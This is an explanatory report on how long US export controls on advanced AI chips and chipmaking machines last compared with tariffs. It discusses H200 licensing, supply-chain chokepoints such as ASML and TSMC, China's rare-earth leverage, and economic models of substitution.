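# How long restrictions on advanced chips last, compared with tariffs

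## Tariffs, export controls and what it means for them to last

A tariff is a tax on imports. It raises the price of a foreign product but leaves the product on sale. An export control forbids selling a product abroad or requires a government licence for the sale. Governments use both against rivals, and since October 2022 the United States has used export controls on a large scale to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Supporters of these controls often consider them more effective than tariffs, partly because they expect the effect to last. They reason that China can find other customers for goods such as furniture but cannot soon find another supplier of the best chips.

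### One shipment, taxed and refused

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders 1,000 H200s, an AI chip that the American firm Nvidia began selling in 2024. *Methodology*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives Nvidia's own round figures of 4 million chips of this generation sold for $100 billion. At that average of $25,000 each, the order would cost $25 million.

A 25% tariff adds $6.25 million, and the chips still arrive. The importing company hands the money to customs, but it may not be the one left poorer. If Nvidia holds its price, the buyer bears the whole tax. If Nvidia drops the price to $22,000 to keep the customer, the duty falls to $5,500 a chip and the buyer pays $27,500 in all. The buyer is then out $2,500 and Nvidia $3,000. For tariffs in general, research suggests that consumers end up bearing the cost, according to the Tax Policy Center's *What are tariffs?*

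If the government instead refuses a licence for the same order, the chips are not exported and the treasury collects nothing. Nvidia loses a $25 million sale unless another customer takes the chips, which is likely while AI companies want more of them than they can get. The Chinese company keeps its money but loses the use of the chips. How much that hurts depends on its next best option. If a local chip does the same job for $30,000, the refusal costs the buyer $5,000 a chip, which is less than the tariff would have. If nothing else does the job, the buyer can't replace the chips at any price. The same written rule can therefore be milder than a tariff or far harsher.

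In 2026 the H200 has been subject to both tariffs and export controls. Whether an American export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). Until January 2026 the Bureau, the Commerce Department office in charge of these licences, presumed that it would deny any application to sell an H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that sales to China and Macau will not exceed half of sales for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before they leave the country.

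The easier license review covers only exports from the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), so a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States on its way to China to qualify. When it enters, it is subject to a 25% tariff. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) announced that tariff the day before the licensing rule took effect, with an exemption for chips that help build up the American technology supply chain. Importers can often get a duty refunded when goods leave the country again, but White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* notes that this one is not refunded, so it effectively taxes exports to China.

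Paying the US charge on H200 chips does not guarantee their delivery to China, because Beijing has restricted imports of them too. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that around 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

The H200 toll is unusual because it falls on a Chinese buyer, while the target in most tariff disputes is a seller. When the United States taxes Chinese goods, Chinese firms look for customers elsewhere, cut their prices, route goods through a third country or press for an exemption. A chip control targets buyers, who then look for other ways to get chips. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes ways round the controls, including smuggling through intermediaries in third countries, buying chips designed to fall just below the legal limit, and renting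 remote access to chips in foreign data centres. Some chips also arrive under licence. The slowest option is for the target to make its own chips.

### What the measures are for

Tariffs were once mainly a source of revenue. Governments in rich countries now use them mostly to protect domestic industries or as leverage in negotiations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Tariff Policy* (2024). Protection conflicts with raising revenue, because a tariff earns a steady income only if people keep buying the foreign product. A tariff high enough to keep out every foreign car protects carmakers completely but raises no money.

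Export controls also serve a mixture of purposes. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Edward Fishman (2026) separates three aims of economic pressure: to stigmatise a government, to deny it a capability, and to coerce it into changing a policy. The chip controls began as an attempt to deny a capability. In September 2022, the month before they appeared, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, rejected the older American practice of staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He argued that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He added that controls could wear down an adversary over time if governments made them "robust, durable, and comprehensive".

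Denial and coercion require a country to use the same advantage in opposite ways. Fishman gives the example of a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. To deter it by threatening a cut-off, Washington should let China grow dependent on American technology and hold the threat in reserve. But to make China less able to invade, it should cut off the technology now. He finds both views inside the Trump administration, where one camp wants tighter chip rules and another wants China "addicted" to American chips.

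The aim also determines how long a measure needs to last. A coercive tariff has worked if a government drops it after six weeks because the other side gave way, but a denial measure that ends that soon has achieved almost nothing. A chip control might succeed completely at denial without ever changing a Chinese policy.

### Two ways of lasting

Legal durability is how long a measure stays in force before a government repeals, suspends or loosens it. Effective durability is how long the measure keeps causing the shortage or cost it was meant to cause. People often cite evidence about one when arguing about the other.

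An invented case shows how much a ban's legal life can differ from its effective life. Country A is the only maker of a machine that polishes lenses, and Country B needs fifty of them for a new factory. A bans the sale and keeps the ban for twenty years, but in the fourth year B's engineers build a machine that works just as well. The ban has a legal life of twenty years and an effective life of four. If A instead lifts the ban after two years, but the manufacturer has by then promised its output to other customers and needs three years to fill a new order, B's factory stands idle for five years in total.

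A tariff's legal life can also differ from its effective life. If A taxes B's lenses and B's exporters find equally good customers elsewhere within a year, the tariff may stay in the customs schedule for another decade without costing them anything more. It could still protect A's own lens makers throughout that decade, so its effective life again depends on whether the aim is to hurt B's exporters or to protect domestic producers.

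Legal durability is fairly easy to observe, since governments publish their rules. Effective durability is harder, because it needs a comparison with a world in which the measure never existed. Suppose a country would have had 100,000 chips without a control but has 40,000 with it, a shortfall of 60,000 chips, or 60%. Two years later, it would have had 300,000 but has 240,000. The shortfall is still 60,000 chips, but that is now 20%. The control's effect is unchanged in number of chips, but has fallen by two thirds as a share of what the country would have had. People who estimate how long a control works have to choose between these measures, and they often don't state their choice.

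If Beijing turns away H200 chips that Washington has licensed, Chinese companies go without them, but the American rule no longer causes that part of the shortage.

### What an AI chip does and how analysts count them

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model's outputs improve. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and much of it can be done at the same time. An AI chip is a processor built to do such arithmetic in parallel. The combined processing capacity of many AI chips is called compute, and companies need it both to train a model and to run it for users.

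AI developers need many chips because training a leading model takes so much computation. The H100, the Nvidia chip from which the H200 descends, has a rated speed of about 2,000 trillion simple operations per second. The largest training run listed in one Epoch AI summary, for xAI's model Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. One H100 running at its full rated speed would take nearly 8,000 years to do that. With 100,000 H100s, it would take 29 days, or about ten weeks if the chips averaged 40% of their rated speed. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), frontier projects, which build the most capable general-purpose models of the day, need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. Chips and the computing time to run them make up more than half of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found a breakdown.

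Chips also age quickly. For leading designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. A stockpile bought before a ban therefore loses much of its value for training frontier models within a few years, and a country that wants to stay at the frontier needs a steady supply of new chips. Ageing also weakens a control set at a fixed level of performance, because the chips it covers fall further behind the frontier each year.

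Chips differ so much in power that a simple count is misleading, so analysts often convert the count into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for an H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. ("8-bit" refers to how precisely the chip stores each number.) Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

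American rules use a related unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. A November 2026 rule on remote access sets one of its limits at 12 million TPP. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) equates that with about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each.

Both units are based on rated specifications and leave out a good deal, most clearly memory. An H200 has about the same arithmetic rating as an H100, so it counts as one H100e. But it holds 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, and moves data between memory and processor at 4.8 terabytes per second against 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory repeatedly, and it may spend much of its time waiting for them. The January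 2026 licensing rule therefore sets two ceilings for case-by-case review, one on TPP and one on memory speed.

An H100e total also leaves out networking and software. A hundred thousand chips can train one model only if cables and switches let them exchange results fast enough. Two chips with equal ratings can do very different amounts of useful work if engineers have spent ten years tuning programs for one and one year for the other.

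These omissions can make a large difference. The world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, as measured by an Epoch AI index that includes memory and communication between chips. Plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. An H100e figure is a decent first measure of how much hardware a country has, but a weaker guide to what the country can do with it, and it doesn't show who is renting it.

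### The claim

People have compared the chip controls with tariffs since the controls began. In Fortune (2022), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the new chip bans much tougher than anything in Donald Trump's first term. He said Trump's tariffs were large in dollar terms but had almost no effect on the balance of trade.

Fishman has since generalized the argument. He uses "chokepoint" only for a product or service that one country, or a few close allies, supply almost alone, that buyers cannot replace in the short term, and that the supplier can withhold without much harm to itself. The United States buys only about 13% of the world's imports, so a country shut out of the American market can still sell almost everywhere else. Whoever controls a chokepoint typically holds close to 90% of supply, which is roughly Nvidia's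 share of AI chips, so a country cut off from that supply has to manage with what remains.

The strongest version of the claim is that refusing to sell a chokepoint input has a longer-lasting effect than a tariff. The argument is that a tariff leaves the product on sale and the rest of the world open, so firms adjust and the effect fades. A country refused a chokepoint input cannot adjust until it has rebuilt an industry, which can take many years. If the input improves every year and users need ever larger amounts of it, the target has to catch up with a supplier that keeps improving, and the shortage persists. The supplying country loses little by refusing, so its government also has less reason to lift the restriction. For AI, the claim adds that developers who lack compute will build weaker models, or build them later, for as long as the shortage lasts.

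Fishman himself gives a reason for doubt. He writes that targets begin to adapt as soon as a control takes effect, by finding workarounds and other suppliers and by investing in their own production. Every refusal to sell also gives them, and any country that fears being next, a reason to pay for substitutes that nobody would otherwise have funded.

The claim raises three questions. The first is whether restrictions of this kind have in fact outlasted tariffs, both in law and in effect. The second is where the leverage comes from. The usual comparison is between a tariff on replaceable goods and a refusal to sell irreplaceable ones, so it changes two things at once. A ban on selling furniture would be a weak weapon, while a steep tax on a product that only one country makes might hurt for decades. The leverage may therefore come mostly from the scarcity of substitutes, with the refusal adding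 little. The third question is what this means for frontier AI, where a chip shortage matters only insofar as it changes which models people can build and use, and how soon.

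## How concentrated supply of chips and chipmaking machines creates leverage

A government can cut off a supply only if its laws bind the suppliers, and the cut-off hurts only if nobody else can fill the orders. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, gave this kind of power its usual name. It argued that global trade and finance run through networks with a few central hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can shut an adversary out (the "chokepoint effect") or gather information from what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Washington uses the chokepoint effect when it refuses a licence for a chip shipment. An American cloud company that rents the same chips to a foreign customer can identify the customer and end the rental.

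A tariff needs no hub, only a home market that foreigners want to sell to.

### What counts as a chokepoint

Fishman sets three conditions for a chokepoint: a near-monopoly, no quick substitute, and little harm to the country that uses it. Medical masks failed the second condition. In January 2020 the United States bought about three quarters of its medical masks from China, and domestic producers met less than a tenth of demand. China curbed exports and American shelves emptied. But masks are simple to make, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks.

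Canada sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States and can't quickly redirect them, so an American tariff could do it great damage. But the tariff would also hurt Americans, which weakens it as leverage. The economist David Henderson estimated that a 25% tariff would cost them about $700 per household. Washington exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the effective tariff rate was 3.1%.

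Most tariffs create little leverage because the country imposing them buys only a small share of the target's exports. If the United States buys 13% of a country's exports, in line with its share of world imports, a tariff that halves those sales reduces the country's total exports by 6.5%, even if its exporters find no new customers. A tariff that stops the trade completely reduces them by 13%. By contrast, a buyer of AI chips that is cut off from Nvidia loses access to more than 85% of the market.

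The 13% is a world average, and Canada is far from it. The 85% is Nvidia's share of current sales, which is not quite the same as the share of the market that a refusal closes to a buyer. A country that made up a tenth of world demand could in principle buy all it needed from the other 15%, if those suppliers were willing to sell. In practice, most of them, such as AMD and Google, are also American and use the same Taiwanese factories as Nvidia, so the comparison overstates how many alternatives a refused buyer has.

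### Who supplies each step

Many sources report market shares along the supply chain, in different units. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, converted many of them to one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A lone supplier scores 10,000 and five equal suppliers score 2,000. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Most of the figures below describe 2025 and were current in July 2026. The fabrication figure originated in a 2021 source, although *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* in The Straits Times still put Taiwan's share above 90% in April 2026.

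| Step | Leading suppliers and share | Index | Home of the suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, 86% | not available | United States |
| Design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 | United States (one is German-owned) |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Factories in Taiwan, 92% | not available | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57%; Samsung and Micron supply the rest | 4,174 | South Korea, United States |
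| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 | Taiwan |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | Netherlands |
| Chipmaking machines of all kinds | Five firms, 70% | not available | United States, Japan, Netherlands |

**Chip design.** Nvidia is the best-known company in the table, but its chip designs may be the easiest product there to imitate. Like Apple and Qualcomm, it designs chips and pays other companies to make them. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) explains that companies do this because they expect design to earn higher margins than fabrication. A newcomer needs engineers, design software and a factory willing to make its chips. Google, Amazon and Huawei have all designed AI chips. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei's best chip of late 2025 had specifications close to those of Nvidia's H100,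 though he thought it performed quite a bit worse in use. Nvidia's software is harder to reproduce, because developers have spent nearly twenty years writing programs for it. Chip design meets Fishman's test for market share, but whether buyers lack substitutes depends heavily on who controls the factories.

**Design software.** Engineers lay out billions of transistors with programs from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. A rival would have to write its own programs and persuade chip factories to supply detailed files on what their production lines can make. According to Deloitte, a region that loses access may have to fall back on older, less efficient production processes or develop its own tools. The three firms' combined 74% market share is not a near-monopoly, but all three have to follow American export rules, so to Beijing they look more like one supplier. Frontier AI developers also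 look more concentrated when counted by country. Akimitsu gives a concentration index of about 490 by company in 2025 and about 5,500 by country in 2026.

The American attempt to rebuild leading-edge chip fabrication shows some of the difficulties a newcomer faces. The United States can buy any machine it likes and has offered roughly $50 billion in subsidies. Even so, Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that chips made there cost over 25% more, by industry executives' estimates, and that new American plants can be a generation behind because Taiwan keeps its latest technology at home at first. Besides machines, a factory needs the practical knowledge to get a high share of working chips from each silicon wafer, and much of that knowledge comes only from production.

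Chip fabrication clearly meets the conditions on market share and substitutes. The amount of self-harm depends on what the supplier withholds. TSMC can turn away Chinese designers of AI chips and lose some customers, while stopping all of Taiwan's output would cripple the American economy as well as the Chinese one.

Manufacturers stack **high-bandwidth memory (HBM)** in thin layers and place it beside the processor, so that data reaches the processor quickly. Three companies make all the HBM produced in commercial quantities, according to Akimitsu's figures. A newcomer has to make good memory chips, thin them, stack them and connect the layers without ruining too many. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a generation that Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI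 industry hard* reported in December 2026. CXMT's output is therefore not yet a substitute for the established suppliers' HBM.

**Advanced packaging** joins the processor and its memory into one working part. Even chips made in the United States have to go to Taiwan for this step, according to The Straits Times. Packaging's index of 8,100 is among the highest in the table, but it probably overstates how hard packaging is to copy. The wiring in a package is much coarser than the circuits on a chip, so a newcomer doesn't need the most advanced lithography. TSMC dominates packaging partly because it is convenient to package chips near the factory that made them.

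A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. It has never sold one to China, and the Netherlands has blocked such exports since 2019. A competitor would need a light source that fires a laser at droplets of molten tin, extremely smooth mirrors, and suppliers for thousands of other parts.

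Older DUV machines also matter because Huawei's AI chips depend on the best of them, called immersion machines, which print through a thin layer of water. Nick Brown, co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a Washington think tank, argues in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that lithography is by far the hardest tool for China to replace. He points to the price of the machines and to ASML's research budget, which is larger than those of toolmakers with much wider product ranges. He doesn't expect China to make good enough DUV machines in large numbers until some time in the 2030s. Yet the supply that Brown considers the strongest point of leverage was still largely open in 2024 and 2025, when China imported about 90 immersion machines a year.

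Besides lithography machines, chip factories need equipment to deposit thin films, etch them away and inspect the result. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead this business. These machines are generally less of a chokepoint than lithography because most types have several makers. Brown expects China to replace the etching and deposition tools first.

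The maker of a chipmaking machine usually supplies its spare parts, software updates and specialist engineers, so market shares are a poor guide to leverage over servicing. A new service provider would have to learn to maintain equipment that another company designed. Esposito and Sergi (2026) report in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* that ASML and Tokyo Electron still service machines inside Chinese factories, including repairs and small upgrades.

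Servicing lets a supplier keep some leverage over a machine after selling it, but a supplier keeps much less over a chip. Brown distinguishes three ways in which China gets computing power. The United States can cut off rented chips at any time. It loses its leverage over a chip once it is exported, although it can refuse to sell the next one. It has very little leverage over chips that China makes with its own supply chain. This is why people who want controls to last tend to care more about the machines than about any one shipment of chips.

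### Taxing a scarce input and refusing it

Akimitsu gives a reason to doubt that taxing a scarce product would have the same effect as restricting its supply, even if scarcity is the main source of leverage. A small percentage rise in an input's price raises the cost of a product by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of the cost. If an input accounts for 1% of the cost of making a chip, a 100% tax on it raises that cost by 1%, provided the factory keeps using the same amount, whereas losing the input entirely stops production.

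The gap between a tariff and a refusal to sell is narrower for an AI developer buying finished chips. If chips were half of its costs, a 25% tariff would raise those costs by 12.5%, a serious burden. The gap is widest for cheap, indispensable inputs, such as a spare part that a $70 million lithography machine cannot run without. A tariff on such a part would have the same effect as a refusal only if the rate were so high that nobody paid it.

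### How American rules reach foreign factories

Most of the machines and chips in the table come from outside the United States. Normally, only Dutch law would govern a machine that a Dutch company builds at home and sells to China. The foreign direct product rule, however, extends American controls to foreign-made goods that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology or software.

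Suppose a Korean company makes memory in Korea for a Chinese customer, using American design software and American etching machines. Using those tools can be enough to bring the memory under American law, provided the product and its buyer or destination also fall within the terms of the rule. The company then needs a licence from the US government, even though the goods never enter the United States. If it ships without one, it risks a fine or losing access to the American tools and software. The rule is itself a use of chokepoint power, because a foreign company that could easily replace its American tools would have much less to fear from it.

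A separate test is based on how much controlled American content a foreign product contains. In December 2024 the United States used both routes to extend its control over chipmaking equipment. According to ICLE, a law and economics research centre, Gregory Allen thinks the new provisions could cover such equipment from any company on Earth. But Washington exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls. In November 2026 it also tightened the terms on which foreign factories may make Chinese-designed chips, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

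Those exemptions show that politics limits Washington's legal reach. Washington can threaten ASML, but the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and the lost sales would be Dutch. At $60 million to $80 million each, 90 immersion machines bring in $5.4 billion to $7.2 billion a year, and China has been taking nearly two thirds of ASML's exports of them. The condition of little self-harm is therefore met for the United States but not, or only barely, for ASML, which would have to refuse the sales. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to all of China and use the foreign direct product rule to make allies follow. Esposito and Sergi link the bill to a worry that American influence over European and Japanese toolmakers is fading.

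If allies don't adopt similar controls, their companies can pick up the lost business. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) modelled a complete break in semiconductor trade between the United States and China. In the model, American firms lost about $77 billion of sales in the first year. South Korean firms gained $21 billion, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion, together about four fifths of the American loss. Long's employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, wants export controls kept to a minimum, and a complete break goes far beyond a ban on AI chips. Still, allies have a real incentive to keep selling to China, and a similar incentive divided the Western allies during the Cold War.

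It can be hard to tell which government holds the leverage. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts positions in the AI supply chain both by where a company has its headquarters and by where the work takes place. Swiss-based companies are linked to nine positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, though Vietnamese companies are linked to only one position. Hosting either the headquarters or the work does not by itself give a government control. Nvidia has its headquarters in California and gets its chips mostly from Taiwan, so the United States and Taiwan can each interrupt the supply, but neither can guarantee it alone.

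### How exposed each side is

Market shares show who could withhold supply, but not how much that would cost each economy. In an October 2026 study summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Daniel Carey estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Carey traced chips through input-output tables and modelled both a shock to Taiwan's supply and a decoupling.

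An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. If a carmaker buys no chips directly but spends 10% of its revenue on electronics, and the electronics makers spend 30% of theirs on chips, each dollar of cars contains three cents' worth of chips, although trade figures for the car industry would show none. Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Hidden Exposure*, traced purchases back in this way and showed that American dependence on foreign suppliers, especially China, is much larger than it appears in ordinary trade data.

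China assembles a large share of the world's electronics, which probably explains part of its greater exposure. This also makes the 2.7 a limited guide to the effects on AI. A shortage that closed laptop and phone factories would count heavily in such a measure, while AI developers need a fairly small number of very specific chips. Many input-output tables don't separate chips from computers and other electronics. *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, an OECD paper, used newly built data to separate them. The basic method also assumes that industries keep buying inputs in the same proportions, so it describes the first months of a shock better than later years, when buyers have had time to find substitutes.

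Another estimate shows a smaller gap between the two countries. A confidential 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association found that losing Taiwan's chips would cut output by 11% in the United States and 16% in China, according to Newsmax. China's proportional loss would be about one and a half times as large. The two ratios measure different things, but both point to China as the more exposed side. Still, an 11% fall in output would do about twice the damage of the 2008 recession. No American government could dismiss that much harm to its own economy, so a general loss of Taiwan's chips is a danger to both countries and not a threat Washington can use.

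### The objection that supply chains are not linear

Chipmaking machines contain chips, as well as rare-earth minerals that China refines, so a country can control one chokepoint and be vulnerable at another. The chokepoint argument tends to leave out these loops and treat supply as a line. In Akimitsu's framework, for example, supply runs in one direction from minerals to AI models, and whoever controls a scarce input has power over everyone further along. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) treats power as the damage a country can do to another for each unit of damage to its own industries, and shows that two countries can both have a lot of it through different supply chains. The model covers only the short run and leaves out adjustment, so it doesn't show whose power would last longer.

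China has inputs it can withhold. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and produces about 99% of its primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. A low overall share can still include a few inputs with no other source. The Wilson Center's *Dependencies in the US Semiconductor Industry* counted 30 goods at the first stage of chipmaking for which the United States gets at least half its imports from one country, and none at the third stage.

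By restricting rare earths, China could apparently do far more economic damage than it would suffer. It earned about $3.4 billion from exporting them and their magnets in 2024. Fishman cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that a 30% disruption to American supplies of just one rare earth, neodymium, would cost more than $600 billion. Even if China gave up all $3.4 billion, it would do over $170 of damage for each dollar it lost. The estimate is hard to test, but the effect on policy is easier to see. When Beijing restricted rare earths in April 2025, Ford briefly closed a factory, and Washington cut its tariffs in return for a suspension of the restrictions. Later that year the Commerce Department tightened its export rules, Beijing announced far wider restrictions, and Washington withdrew the new rules and began to ease limits on sales of Nvidia's chips.

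Fishman still thinks the American chokepoints are harder to escape than China's. Refining rare earths is expensive and dirty, but other countries know how to do it. A typical mining project takes nine years to reach production, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the United States could break China's hold in two years. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) argues that reserves and second suppliers could greatly reduce China's leverage even if the United States does not become self-sufficient. If they are right, China's leverage will fade well before the leverage that comes from ASML's machines. But China's leverage only has to last long enough to get the chip controls loosened, and Rhodium Group expects fear of retaliation to keep Washington from committing fully to those controls.

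## What economic theory says about substitution over time

A chokepoint keeps its force only while buyers cannot replace the input. Economists often describe how replaceable an input is with a constant-elasticity production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output:

Y = A · [a · X^r + (1 − a) · Z^r]^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output. X is the amount of the scarce input and Z is the amount of everything else, both on a scale where 1 is the normal amount. The weight a is X's share of total cost when supply is normal. A is the general efficiency of production and equals 1 here.

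The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily a producer can replace X with Z. If X becomes 1% more expensive relative to Z, the producer uses about σ% less of it relative to Z. If σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. Economists call inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The exponent r is σ rewritten to fit the formula. Fishman's condition that a chokepoint have no quick substitute means that σ is low in the short run.

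Suppose an input has a weight of 0.1 and a foreign government blocks 90% of its supply, while the supply of everything else stays the same. X falls to 0.1. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so the bracket equals 0.1/0.1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Output is 1/1.9, or 0.53, a loss of 47%. The same restriction reduces output by only about 13% at an elasticity of 2, and by 82% at an elasticity of 0.2.

Suppose instead that the government taxes the input, and its price rises by 25%. The input makes up 10% of costs, so total cost rises by at most 2.5%, and by slightly less if the producer can use less of it.

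| Elasticity | Output lost if half the input is missing | Output lost if 90% is missing | Rise in total cost from a 25% price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 13% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 7% | 21% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 82% | 2.4% |

The damage from a near-total refusal varies sixfold with the elasticity, but the cost of the tariff hardly changes. To make producers cut their use of the input by 90% relative to other inputs, a tariff would have to roughly triple the input's price if the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price would have to rise a hundredfold, which requires a tariff of 9,900% and is effectively a ban.

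The table also shows how much leaks weaken a control. At an elasticity of 0.5, a buyer that gets half its normal supply instead of a tenth avoids about four fifths of the loss.

For an AI developer, a weight of 0.1 is too low, because computing makes up more than half of the spending at leading AI companies. With a weight of 0.5, losing 90% of the chips would cut output by 82% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by 57% even at an elasticity of 2.

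### Why substitution gets easier with time

In the first weeks of a shortage, a factory has to work with its existing machines, designs and contracts. Within a year or two it can approve new suppliers and redesign the product, and eventually someone may invent a way to do without the input. The elasticity therefore rises with time. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) uses 0.5 for the short run. It also cites Peter and Ruane's work on Indian factories, which found elasticities between broad categories of materials well above 1 in the long run and much lower over shorter periods. If the elasticity in the example above rose from 0.5 to 2 while the rule stayed the same, the loss from the refusal would shrink from 47% of output to 13%.

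The clearest measurements of slow adjustment come from tariffs. The trade elasticity is the percentage by which imports change when a tariff raises their price by 1%. It is hard to estimate because governments often change tariffs in response to trade. Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023), in *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities*, addressed this problem using a World Trade Organization (WTO) rule that members must charge all other members the same basic tariff unless they have a special trade agreement. They compared small exporters, which are unlikely to have caused a change in that tariff, with exporters whose trade agreements shielded them from it. Their data covered 183 economies and more than 5,000 product categories from 1995 to 2018.

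"The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities" found that the elasticity of imports with respect to tariffs was −0.76 in the year after a tariff change and about −2 in the long run, which took seven to ten years to reach. At those values, a new and permanent 10% tariff would reduce imports by about 7% after a year and 17% after a decade. Long-run values for broad groups of products ranged from −0.75 to −5.

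These results complicate the idea that a tariff's effect fades. The effect on trade between the two countries grows for most of a decade, so a tariff may protect a home industry better over time, even if the exporter has found customers elsewhere. The seven to ten years don't show how long a country needs to replace chips it has been refused, because buyers have much more reason to hurry after a refusal than after a small tariff change.

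Some inputs remain hard to replace even in the long run. *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (2026) combined thousands of published estimates of how much demand for electricity falls when its price rises by 1%. Demand fell by 0.16% in the short run, 0.33% in the intermediate run and 0.38% in the long run, so the response roughly doubled and then levelled off. These figures don't cover AI chips.

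Even a very low elasticity may understate the damage in the first months. The formula assumes that producers make the best use of whatever they have and that prices direct scarce inputs to the most valuable uses. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* argues that neither happens at first. A carmaker that lacks one cheap chip stops its assembly line, and its workers stand idle. In the paper's example, the supply of integrated circuits, a $500 billion market, falls by 5%. In the long run that costs about 5% of the market's value, or $25 billion. In the short run it stops production of 5% of all the final goods that need the circuits. These goods are worth about $5 trillion in total, so the loss is $250 billion, ten times as much.

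In the period between these extremes, prices have begun to direct the remaining chips to the users who value them most. A cut-off country can also allocate its chips by decree to its strongest AI developers. Its best models would then be set back less than the size of the national shortage suggests.

### What network models of sanctions add

The production function describes a single producer, while network models link thousands of them and can trace how a steelmaker's shortage of coal reduces the steel available to a carmaker. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, modelled cutting off trade between each of the 3,160 possible pairs among 80 economies. The model uses an input-output table with 50 industries in each country. It leaves 10% of the trade between the two countries in place, because no sanction stops all trade. Firms then find new partners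 for 70% of the trade they have lost. Each producer's output falls according to a production function with an elasticity of 0.5, and the shortfall passes to its customers, and to theirs, until output stops changing.

A break between the United States and China reduces gross economic activity by 1.4% in China and 0.6% in the United States. In the median pair of countries, one loses more than four times as large a share as the other. About three fifths of China's loss comes from losing customers, which would also happen under a prohibitive tariff, and about two fifths comes from missing inputs.

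These losses depend mostly on the assumption that firms never replace 30% of lost trade. Losses rise almost in proportion to that share, so halving it to 15% would roughly halve the damage on both sides. The model assumes how much trade firms can replace, though this is close to what a study of effective durability needs to find out. The comparison between countries is less sensitive to the model's assumptions. Bhattathiripad and Veetil tried 13 combinations of assumptions, and in each of them the stronger side stayed the same in at least 99% of pairs.

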